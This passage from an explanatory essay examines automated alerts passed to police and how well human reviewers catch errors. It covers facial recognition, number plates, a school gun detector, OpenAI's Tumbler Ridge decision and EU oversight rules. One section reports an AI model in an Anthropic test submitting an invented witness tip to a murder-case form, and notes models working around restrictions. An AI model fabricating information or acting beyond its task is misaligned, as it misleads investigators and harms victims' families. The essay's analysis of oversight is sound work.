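Nobody has established that the match was wrong. Tolbert may be the killer, in which case excluding the gun would do great harm. But whether a magistrate needed to know about the facial recognition search cannot depend on what police later found. A magistrate who knew could have asked how large the gallery was, who else the software had listed, and what evidence besides his appearance connected Tolbert to the killing. If police had gathered that evidence first, they would have lost nothing by telling the magistrate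 about the search.

### Two suits without findings

Robert Dillon lives in Fort Myers, Florida, more than 300 miles from Jacksonville Beach, where someone tried to lure a child at a fast-food restaurant. Jacksonville Beach police asked the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office for help, and its face search returned Dillon as a 93% match. Police arrested him in August 2024, nine months after the incident. According to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), he had never been to the city. Prosecutors later dropped the charge.

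Dillon sued in June 2026. He alleges that police used the match to obtain a warrant while concealing evidence that he could not have committed the crime. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) says police let software "stand in for an investigation". It names the city, two individuals and the Jacksonville sheriff as defendants, but drops the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which was in the original suit. It asks for a ruling that the police broke the law and an order against them. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

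One agency ran the facial recognition search in Dillon's case and another obtained the warrant, so each can blame the other. The sheriff can say he supplied only a lead, and the city's officers can say they trusted specialists. A clear agreement about which agency must look for corroboration would remove both excuses and be easy to write.

Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent more than five months in jail after police in Fargo, North Dakota, used facial recognition to link her to a bank fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges in December 2025, after her lawyer obtained bank records showing she was in Tennessee at the time. Her lawsuit is pending, and no court has ruled on whether Fargo police violated her rights.

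Both cases involve long distances, so police should have checked where the suspect was at the time of the crime. A detective usually has time to do this before asking another state to make an arrest. Bank statements and employers' timesheets don't depend on a face match, and either could clear a suspect before an arrest as easily as after it. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026), an investigation of a Jacksonville arrest for the news site Florida Trib, reports that the ordeal cost an innocent man $45,000. Police pay little of that unless a lawsuit succeeds, so they have little financial reason to check first.

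### Fifteen known arrests and no error rate

ACLU of Florida's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, issued when Dillon sued in June 2026, counts him among 15 people known to have been wrongfully arrested this way in the United States. Biometric Update called Killinger's case "at least the twelfth" such case, and CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) put the number at over a dozen.

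Fifteen is a minimum, because a case is counted only if the arrested person learns that police used facial recognition, proves that the match was wrong, and finds a lawyer or journalist to publicise it. Police may not mention the search in their reports, as the dispute in Ohio shows. The count also misses people who plead guilty to a minor charge to get out of jail, and innocent people who were home alone during the crime and cannot prove it. The known cases mostly involve people with unusually good evidence of innocence, such as a late pregnancy, different fingerprints or a home hundreds of miles away.

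Even an exact number of wrongful arrests would not give an error rate without the total number of arrests that followed a match. Fifteen wrongful arrests would be 1% of 1,500 arrests but only 0.01% of 150,000. No national body publishes that total, so defenders of the technology can't show that it is reliable by pointing to how few cases are known, and critics can't treat 15 cases as proof that it usually fails.

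"The error rate" could also mean several different rates. A search may list 73 people, an analyst may choose one, and a detective may arrest that person or drop the lead. The share of wrong names falls at each step if the analyst and detective do their jobs well. A wrong candidate whom the analyst rejects loses nothing. Someone deciding whether to sign a warrant needs to know the share of analysts' chosen leads that are correct, measured before any line-up.

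Most of the people in the known cases are Black, according to Biometric Update, although Killinger is white. Studies that the ACLU cited in *Woodruff* found more false matches for people of colour, women and young people, which is probably part of the explanation. Galleries of arrest photographs also contain more people from the groups that police arrest most, so even software that was equally accurate for everyone would wrongly match more innocent people from those groups. Fifteen cases are too few to separate the two effects.

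A police department could measure its own error rate fairly cheaply. It could mix security stills of volunteers into its analysts' ordinary work, with only some of the volunteers included in the gallery of photos being searched, and record how often the analysts name the wrong person or correctly name nobody. The volunteers missing from the gallery matter most, because any name an analyst gives for them is wrong. The department should also log every real search, including those that lead nowhere, and fully investigate a random sample using evidence such as fingerprints and location records. Convictions alone would be a poor test, because a jury or a defendant considering a plea may also have believed the match.

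## Automated alerts passed to the police from number plates, a school camera and chatbots

A patrol officer who hears that a passing car is stolen, or that someone at a school may have a gun, often has only minutes to check the alert, whereas a detective with a face match can usually take a day. The alert may already have gone through several people, each of whom can assume that someone else has checked it.

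### One wrong digit in San Francisco

An automatic number-plate reader photographs passing cars, turns each plate into text and compares the text with a list of wanted vehicles. On the night of 30 March 2009, a reader on a San Francisco police car photographed Denise Green's burgundy Lexus. Her plate was 5SOW350, but the software read it as 5SOW750, which was on the list.

San Francisco police knew that the readers made such mistakes. Before stopping a car, officers were trained to compare the plate itself with the number the software had read and to confirm that this number was still listed as wanted. *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (Sessions, 2014), a federal appeals court opinion, describes how the officers did not make the comparison.

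Officer Alberto Esparza, whose car carried the plate reader, couldn't make out the plate in the dark, blurry photograph. He and his partner already had a suspect in custody, so he radioed the number in case another officer was nearby and asked the dispatcher to check it. The dispatcher replied that 5SOW750 was wanted and belonged to a grey GMC truck. Because the device had misread the plate, the lookup could only confirm that a different vehicle was wanted.

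Sergeant Ja Han Kim heard this on the radio, saw the Lexus and followed it. He noticed that the first three characters of the plate matched but did not read the rest, even when he stopped behind Green at a red light. A partial match is weak evidence here, because a misread plate usually looks much like the real one. If the software misreads one of seven characters, and each is equally likely to be misread, the first three will still match four times in seven.

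Kim also knew that the wanted plate belonged to a grey truck. The city's lawyers took the mismatch as a sign that the driver had put stolen plates on her car. Thieves do switch plates, but an officer who suspects this has more reason to read the plate. Police in Reno reasoned much as the lawyers did when they decided that Jason Killinger's genuine documents must be fake.

Kim pulled Green over once other officers had arrived. At least four officers pointed guns at her, and Kim handcuffed her while she knelt. The officers searched her and the car, found nothing, and only then ran her full plate number. By Green's account, the stop lasted 18 to 20 minutes.

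### Whose job it was to read the plate

The city argued that checking the plate was the job of the officer in the camera car, while Green argued that the officer making the stop could reasonably be expected to do it. The police department had no policy that settled the question.

The trial judge dismissed Green's suit. He thought Kim had made a "good faith, reasonable mistake", since Esparza had never said that he had *not* compared the plate. The appeals court reversed the dismissal in May 2014. It accepted that officers may rely on what a colleague tells them, so Kim would not have been at fault if Esparza had wrongly reported that the plate matched. But Esparza had not mentioned the comparison, and a jury could find it unreasonable to treat his silence as confirmation. Kim admitted that he would have had no grounds for the stop if he had read the whole plate.

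The judges left a jury to decide whether Kim had reasonable suspicion to stop the car, whether the guns and handcuffs turned the stop into an arrest, and whether the force was excessive. They also refused to give Green judgment without a trial, because a jury might still side with the police.

Kim did not get qualified immunity at that stage either. Existing precedent already barred police from using such aggressive tactics on a cooperative driver unless they had a specific reason to think her dangerous, and a jury could decide that a plate-reader hit did not give them one. Because the court described the right in terms of guns and handcuffs, it did not matter that the technology was new, and the judges did not look for an earlier case about plate readers. In Detroit, by contrast, Judge Levy suggested that the lack of a precedent on face searches would probably have protected the detective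 who arrested Porcha Woodruff.

The ruling also revived Green's claim against the city. The police department could have prevented the confusion by making one officer responsible for checking the plate. The officer making the stop seems the better choice, because he is usually close enough to read the plate and is the last person who can catch the mistake.

### What an 8% error rate would mean

Green's lawyer, Michael Haddad, said plate readers can be wrong as much as 8% of the time, according to the ABA Journal's *City faces suit over police stop based on license-plate reader error*. His figure dates from 2014 and comes from one side of a lawsuit, so it is a poor guide to current cameras. It is also unclear whether he meant 8% of all plates scanned or 8% of hits, and those error rates can be very different.

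Suppose a reader misreads a share *m* of plates. Let *w* be the share of passing cars that are really wanted, and *d* the chance that a misread number happens to be on the list. Then, leaving aside outdated entries,

share of hits that are correct = *w*(1 − *m*) / (*w*(1 − *m*) + *md*).

These invented figures are for 100,000 passing cars when *d* is one in 1,000:

| Plates misread | Wanted cars that pass | Correct hits | Wrong hits | Share of hits that are wrong |
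|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 100 | 92 | 8 | 8% |
| 8% | 10 | about 9 | 8 | 47% |
| 1% | 10 | about 10 | 1 | 9% |

Wanted cars may be much rarer on the road than on the list, because thieves hide them, scrap them or drive them to another state. A reader that gets 92% of plates right could then be wrong in nearly half its hits. Police could measure the share of wrong hits by recording whether each plate matched when an officer checked it. Officers are already supposed to make that check, so recording the result would take little extra work.

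### A cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He told The Baltimore Banner that he had finished a bag of crisps and put the empty bag in his pocket. Minutes later, police officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and bent him over the bonnet of a police car, but found only the crisp bag.

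The county's schools use software from a company called Omnilert, which searches images from about 7,000 cameras for guns. According to The Baltimore Banner, it alerts the principal and safety assistants in the building and security staff in the central office. Particle.news' *Baltimore County Orders Retraining After AI Gun Alert Misreads Doritos*, a news digest that cites district records, gives these times:

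| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert flags a possible gun |
| By 7:06 | Safety staff cancel the alert |
| 7:17 | The principal reports it |
| About 7:23 | Police arrive |

District officials said the principal had not seen the cancellation when the school's resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, asked for support. County police said they had responded to a report of a person with a weapon, and that their response was appropriate for the information they had. Particle.news' *Bodycam Shows Teen Handcuffed After AI Flags Doritos Bag as Gun* reports both statements.

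If these times are right, the district had 11 minutes to tell the principal about the cancellation and another six to call off the police. In *Herring*, the correction reached the investigator after the arrest. At Kenwood, staff had corrected the mistake well before anyone called the police, but the correction didn't reach the principal. The process would also have been too slow if the gun had been real, since 13 minutes passed between the alert and the principal's report.

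### The vendor's account and the investigation

Omnilert said that the image closely resembled a gun, that the company had verified it and forwarded it for assessment, and that the system had worked as designed. A company spokesperson blamed the misidentification on lighting and other factors. The district also said the technology had worked, and its superintendent, Myriam Rogers, defended the programme at a press conference, as GovTech reported.

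If the software's purpose is to send images of possible guns to people who can rule them out, the claim is reasonable up to a point. District staff ruled this one out within about two minutes. But Omnilert's own reviewers had let the image through, so two rounds of human review reached opposite conclusions. The company declined to release the image, so outsiders cannot judge how hard the decision was.

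Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education published an investigation in November 2025. According to The Baltimore Banner, the office found no sign of bias in the system and concluded that Allen's hand movement, not the bag, had set off the alert. It called for more training. The district and the police had already reviewed the incident and, in Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025), promised further steps to make sure staff understood the procedures. They agreed to retrain staff every year.

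Training may help, but the principal would still have to notice a second message while dealing with what looks like an armed student. It would be more reliable if whoever calls the police had to confirm first that the alert is still active, and if every cancellation went to the police dispatcher as well as to school staff. The FBI's rules for its national database already require a similar confirmation before an arrest on a warrant.

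On 7 November, less than three weeks after the Kenwood incident, Omnilert flagged a weapon at Parkville High School in the same county. Police moved students to a safe place and searched the building but found no threat, according to *AI alert system that mistook student's Doritos for a gun*. This response seems to have been less frightening than the one Allen faced, although it disrupted more people.

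Two known false alarms are not enough to calculate an error rate, and the district does not appear to have published the total number of alerts. With so many cameras, even very good software would probably produce many false alerts. If each of the 7,000 cameras caused one every ten years, there would be about 700 a year, or roughly two a day. Guns in view of a school camera are so rare that most alerts would probably be wrong.

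### A tip that a chatbot model invented

In Philadelphia, a machine sent false information directly to the police without human review. On 18 July 2026, the AI company Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models behind its chatbot, had to make up and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, described an unsolved killing and had a form for sending tips to the police.

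The model filled in the form, writing that it might have information and recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026). The page contained no description of a suspect. Anthropic's instructions forbade the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but did not forbid it to submit forms.

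The site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to police. The department learned of it only when Anthropic contacted it on 7 October, 81 days later. It then found the tip in the site's records. Police called the delay "unacceptable". Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes their statement that unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families" and investigators still looking for answers.

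The spam filter kept the tip from harming the investigation, but that was partly luck. Nothing in the wording showed that a machine had written it. If it had got through, a detective could have spent hours looking for a witness who did not exist. A tip that described a real person could have done more harm, and an officer who acted on it would have done so in good faith. In *Hough*, English judges compared a police computer entry to a tip from a member of the public. Police now also have to consider whether a computer wrote a tip that seems to come from the public.

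A stricter spam filter can also discard genuine tips, so it is not an obvious solution. Two vague, unsigned sentences from a nervous witness may look much like what the model sent. The police could check a sample of the messages the filter rejects.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website as one of four types of unintended behaviour. The company judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact, and attributed most of them to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. That description does not fit the tip very well, since the model faced no restriction. It did roughly what its instructions allowed, and the people who wrote them had not considered that a random page might belong to a murder investigation.

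Anthropic said it was changing its training. It also switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Switching off access suits this case better, because it doesn't depend on the model recognising which forms matter.

### An account that OpenAI banned but did not report

The alerts described above were all false. In the case that has done most to change how AI companies deal with the police, the software correctly flagged a dangerous person, but the company decided not to tell anyone.

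On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the account and passed it to human reviewers. The reviewers had to decide whether its user had broken the company's rules and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned her but did not refer her, because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning".

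OpenAI staff debated whether to contact Canadian police, according to a TechCrunch article reposted in the AI Incident Database's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026). Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, published by a law firm critical of the company, says that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to call the police, but the company's leaders decided against it.

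Van Rootselaar got around the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for catching banned users missed. The company found the account only after police had released her name. Banning a user protects the company's service but does little to protect people the user may be planning to hurt.

Nobody can know whether a police visit in June 2025 would have prevented an attack nearly eight months later. Officers might have found weapons or got her help, or found nothing that justified further action. The decision still matters because it removed the chance to find out.

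### How the rule for calling the police changed

OpenAI described its rule publicly later in 2025, after it had banned Van Rootselaar's account. If reviewers found "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others", the company might refer the case to police. Futurism reported that some people objected that this went too far. One worry was swatting, in which someone makes threats in another person's name to get armed police sent to that person's home. These objections came too late to influence the June decision, but they show that a strict rule for referrals had advantages.

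O'Leary's letter, sent 16 days after the shooting, said the company had already loosened its criteria. Reviewers who see a risk of imminent violence can now refer a user even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. OpenAI also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and periodic checks of the thresholds its automated systems use.

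According to O'Leary, if OpenAI found the account today, it would refer it to the police. That is easier to say now that everyone knows what the user went on to do. A fairer test would give reviewers a mix of old cases, including this one, with the outcomes hidden, and count how many harmless users they also referred.

AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal article from May, three months after the shooting, about employees who had raised concerns about OpenAI's failure to report violent chats. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written to the people of Tumbler Ridge that spring that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police.

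### Whether OpenAI had a duty to warn

Victims and their families sued OpenAI and Altman in the United States. In September 2026, 30 new plaintiffs brought the total to 37 claims, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said the new suits resulted from OpenAI walking away from mediation (Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)). The province has since sued too, alleging that OpenAI's leaders rejected a staff recommendation to notify the police (Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*). No court has ruled on that allegation.

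On 3 December the federal judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, who also presided over the TransUnion trial, refused to keep all of Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT conversations secret. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that she ordered their release on 8 December, except for material such as advice on making weapons. The logs should give a better idea of how the chatbot responded to Van Rootselaar and how clear the warning signs were.

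OpenAI filed dozens of motions to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits in September (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*), and asked the court again on 7 December to dismiss them. According to *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the company argues that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. By OpenAI's count, the chatbot refused the shooter's requests over 1,800 times and suggested more than 500 times that she seek professional help.

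The comparison with a therapist is partly apt. A therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge a threat, while OpenAI's reviewers were reading messages from a stranger who might have been writing fiction. But OpenAI had set up a process for deciding when to call the police, and its staff had applied it to this account. The refusals suggest that the chatbot often declined to assist her. They may still help the company less than it hopes because, depending on what the refused prompts were about, they also suggest that its systems had many chances to detect a problem.

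Either ruling could have bad side effects. If reviewing an account creates a duty to warn, a company can reduce its liability by reviewing fewer accounts. If there is no duty, a company that sees a serious threat would not be liable for staying silent. A legislature could avoid both problems by requiring large providers to review flagged threats and protecting them from liability if they follow a reasonable procedure.

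### Wrong reports and missed threats

How sure should a company be before it calls the police? Let *p* be the chance that a flagged user is really planning an attack. Let *B* be the average benefit of reporting someone who is, which is the harm the attack would do multiplied by the chance that police prevent it. Let *H* be the average harm of reporting someone who isn't. Reporting does more good than harm on average when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, or

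*p* > *H* / (*H* + *B*).

If *B* is 999 times as large as *H*, the company should report anyone with more than a one in 1,000 chance of planning an attack. That is a much looser rule than reporting only credible and imminent plans. But nearly all the people reported at that threshold would be innocent, and there would be many of them on a service with hundreds of millions of users.

Suppose 500 million people use a chatbot and 50 of them are planning attacks. These figures are invented:

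| | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Planned attackers reported | 30 | 40 |
| Other people reported | 500 | 5,000 |
| Share of reports that are right | about 6% | about 0.8% |

The looser rule leads to reports on ten more attackers and 4,500 more innocent people, or 450 innocent people for each extra attacker. It is worth adopting if *B* is more than 450 times *H*. Many people would accept that ratio when the possible result is a school shooting, provided police have a good chance of stopping it.

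*H* depends heavily on how the police respond. In a statement to the Globe and Mail that Edelson quotes, OpenAI said that referring users too often could cause "distress" to a young person if officers arrived unannounced. If they arrive as they did for Denise Green and Taki Allen, a wrong report could end in a shooting, so this concern is less trivial than it sounds next to eight deaths. A conversation with someone trained in mental health would do much less damage, so a company could reasonably report more people to a service that responds that way. Users who fear a police visit may also stop telling a chatbot about violent thoughts, and some of them would have benefited from its advice to seek help.

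*B* can also fall, because police who receive thousands of reports and find nothing behind most of them will pay less attention to the next one. The reports need to include how the company chose the user and how often such reports turn out to be right, or officers won't be able to decide which to follow up first.

### What companies publish about their errors

OpenAI publishes figures on government requests for user data. In the second half of 2025, it received 75 requests for the content of users' accounts and disclosed data in 62 cases. It also received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in one. These figures do not show how many users the company reported on its own initiative, or how many of those users were dangerous.

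OpenAI's (2026) policy on government requests allows it to disclose data without a court order on a "good faith belief" that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. Like E-Verify's safe harbour, the quoted standard requires honesty but does not mention how accurate such beliefs have been. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that people can appeal against enforcement decisions such as bans, but restoring an account does not undo a police visit.

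A company could measure wrong reports by asking police what they found in each case and publishing the totals. Missed threats are harder to count. The company could check whether users it had banned but not reported to police were later charged with violent crimes, but to do that it would have to give the authorities, or a trusted third party, the names of many users who had done nothing illegal.

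## European rules requiring human review, and experiments on whether reviewers catch errors

OpenAI's staff reviewed Jesse Van Rootselaar's account because the company had decided that people should check such flags. European Union law requires human review of some kinds of flag. The requirement is based on the assumption that reviewers will usually notice when a flag is wrong, which experiments only partly support.

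### Five rejected matches in six

A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send booking data, known as passenger name records (PNR), to a special unit in each member state. The unit's software compares passengers with databases of wanted people and with preset criteria, such as taking a route that is longer and more expensive than most travellers would choose. Staff must review each match before anyone acts on it.

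A Belgian human rights group challenged the national law that put the directive into effect, and the case, *Ligue des droits humains*, went to the EU's Court of Justice. The CJEU (2022) let the scheme continue but read the directive strictly. It noted that in 2018 and 2019 reviewers had rejected at least five in six of the people the software identified. The underlying figures come from the European Commission (2020):

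| | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Passengers the software flagged | 0.25% | 0.59% |
| Passengers still flagged after human review | 0.04% | 0.11% |
| Share of matches that reviewers rejected | about 84% | about 81% |

The 2019 share is slightly less than five in six, but the court's point still holds. The EU's data protection board, EDPB (2021), applied the 2019 rates to 924 million passengers a year. At those rates, the software would flag about 5.5 million people, staff would clear 4.4 million of them, and the units would pass about a million to other authorities. The estimate is rough because the passenger total is from 2018 and may include flights whose data nobody collected. The board attributed many of the false or unverifiable matches to missing birth dates, which airlines don't always need, whereas TransUnion had the birth dates but did not use them.

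Rejection rates can be much higher in a single country. *Passenger data at German police* (2021) reports that reviewers in Germany kept only 1,960 of 111,588 matches in 2019, or fewer than 2%. Some of the rejected matches were duplicates rather than mistakes about a person.

The court accepted that so many false positives made the system less suitable for fighting terrorism and serious crime, but not unsuitable, because it had helped to identify dangerous passengers. It added that the system's suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning" of the human review. Member states must therefore give reviewers clear and objective criteria and keep records of the reviews. A unit may not pass on a match that gives no reasonable suspicion, and authorities must prefer the reviewer's conclusion to the software's result.

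These are sensible rules, but the court had no independent evidence that the reviewers were accurate. It measured the software's errors by counting how often staff rejected its matches. A correct match that a reviewer wrongly rejected would therefore be counted as a software error, and a wrong match that a reviewer confirmed would be counted as a success. The court's safeguards for the review include record-keeping but no test of how often reviewers are wrong.

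### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, generally gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that seriously affect them and are based solely on automated processing. An obvious way around this rule is to have a person sign off on the computer's answer.

The main ruling on this problem is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA supplied a score and a bank decided whether to lend, so it was unclear whether SCHUFA had made a decision. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's concern that treating the score as mere preparation would leave a "lacuna in legal protection". The court held that producing a score is an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it to decide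 whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the court took its account of the banks' behaviour from the German court that had referred the case. According to that account, a bank refused the loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. Future courts could therefore measure how often a lender's staff approve loans despite low scores. The score counts for less if staff regularly do this for good reasons, but if they almost never do, it is hard to say that a person made the decision.

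The ruling also limits a record keeper's ability to shift responsibility to its customers, as TransUnion had tried to do through its contracts. According to the law firm Michalsons, the court sent the case back to Wiesbaden, where German judges had to decide whether a national exemption allows such scoring.

### What Article 14 asks of reviewers

The EU's AI Act goes further by specifying what a reviewer must be able to do. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias.

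This wording makes it difficult to tell whether a provider has complied. A reviewer can understand automation bias and still follow a wrong flag. Proving that bias caused a particular mistake would require some idea of what an unbiased reviewer would have decided. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily handle such requirements.

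Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. But the rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exception can therefore cover many of the situations where a wrong match could get someone detained.

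A second reviewer catches more errors when the two work independently. If each misses 40% of wrong matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 16%. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer, or both are drawn to the same lookalike, they could both miss close to 40%. In Detroit, an investigator, an analyst and a manager all approved the match to Porcha Woodruff.

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law took effect six days earlier, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from a privacy think tank, gives the new date for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III as 2 December 2027, and shows separate timing for systems intended for public authorities. The European Parliament (2026) says the delay is meant to allow time for technical standards and other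 support. Those standards could require evidence that reviewers catch errors, not just a description of their powers.

### People approving an AI agent's actions

AI agents carry out tasks by themselves, such as sending emails, buying tickets and deleting files. A common safeguard is to ask the user to approve each action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this safeguard on 113 people who did not work in software.

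Each participant supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks the user had set, and the other seven went beyond those tasks, for example by reading private messages or buying a pass to an airport lounge. One group approved or refused each action. A second group saw only the ten actions that an AI model referred to them, including all seven that went beyond the tasks. The third group first set standing rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

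| | Asked about every action | AI model reviewed first | Wrote their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overstepping actions approved when asked | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| All overstepping actions that went ahead | 40% | 46% | 60% |

The people who wrote rules did worst, mostly because they chose "ask" for 81% of the rules and then said yes when prompted. They still let more through when banned actions are included, as in the last row. The result therefore isn't just due to people banning the actions they object to, which would leave more willing people to answer the prompts. After a correction for multiple comparisons, the difference from the first group remained statistically reliable, but the difference from the second did not.

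The second group's result is perhaps the most worrying. The model flagged ten actions for approval, including all seven that overstepped, but people approved nearly half of the overstepping ones. Blocking all ten automatically would have stopped every overstepping action. When a filter is accurate and reviewers can only let through what it would block, human review may be worse than none, although users would probably not accept an agent that blocked three of their 11 necessary actions.

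Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan counted an action as overstepping if the task did not call for it, but a user might welcome it anyway. In the first group, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, which seems harmless. Without that action, the group's approval rate falls from 40% to 32%. Participants also had no real money or messages at stake. They spent an average of about eight seconds on each action, and might have taken longer if the agent had been using their own bank account.

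### Programmers who missed silent defects

Computer code gives a clearer test, because researchers can establish whether it works. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people who could program in Python each worked on six tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In another two, it failed an automatic check, and a comment revealed the fault. In the other two, the code had a silent defect: it passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions.

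Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Average confidence was almost as high after a miss as after a success, so asking reviewers how confident they were would not have identified the bad reviews.

Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was a little more useful, since they tended to rate themselves higher on tasks where they caught the defect. They also spent 10.8 minutes on those tasks, compared with 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code, so the figures don't prove that slower review would have caught more defects.

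Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, though those groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Participants seemed more alert after a visible failure, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the result needs to be replicated.

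Better displays have had mixed results. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. People using an ordinary log of the agent's steps missed small errors that had large effects. A new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final accuracy did not improve meaningfully. An employer that measured only speed and user satisfaction would have considered the new interface a success.

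### From 7% to most of the errors

Estimates of automation bias vary widely. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes one of the most alarming, from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The suggestions were deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%.

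In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), by contrast, pathology experts rarely gave way to AI advice. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with the advice. In 560 advised assessments, they moved to the AI's side of a 25% threshold 67 times. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in 38 (about 7% of all the assessments). Time pressure did not make such reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) used a similar measure to compare cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants dropped their first answer to follow incorrect AI advice in about 4% of cases in one group and 9% in the other.

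The two ways of counting explain part of the gap. The pathologists' 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right or agreed with them, so the chance that an expert will give in to wrong advice must be higher. The radiologists' figures cover only cases with wrong advice. The order may also matter. The pathologists had committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, while a radiologist who sees the AI's suggestion first may never form her own view.

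Several experiments suggest that people defer to machines no more than to other people. *Source-Dependent Deference* also describes a study by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made readers less accurate regardless of its label.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) reached a similar result in the Netherlands. In three experiments, with 605 people, 904 people and 1,345 civil servants, participants made a hypothetical staffing decision after seeing a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. There was no correct answer to compare the predictions with, so the algorithm had no error rate. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second experiment, they followed advice from either source more readily when it fitted an ethnic stereotype.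 The civil servants in the third did not, possibly because they took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefits fraud.

This is good news about attitudes to computers, but it doesn't help a person who has been wrongly flagged. If a reviewer would trust a human expert just as much, the wrong flag still goes through. A machine can also repeat the same bad advice thousands of times, which few human experts could do.

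The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested reviewers on a different kind of fault, discrimination. About 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI or one that discriminated. They followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one. This study has no simple error rate either, because the fault lay in the pattern of recommendations. A reviewer who sees one application at a time may be unable to notice that the system keeps recommending against the same group.

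### Faces that the software selected

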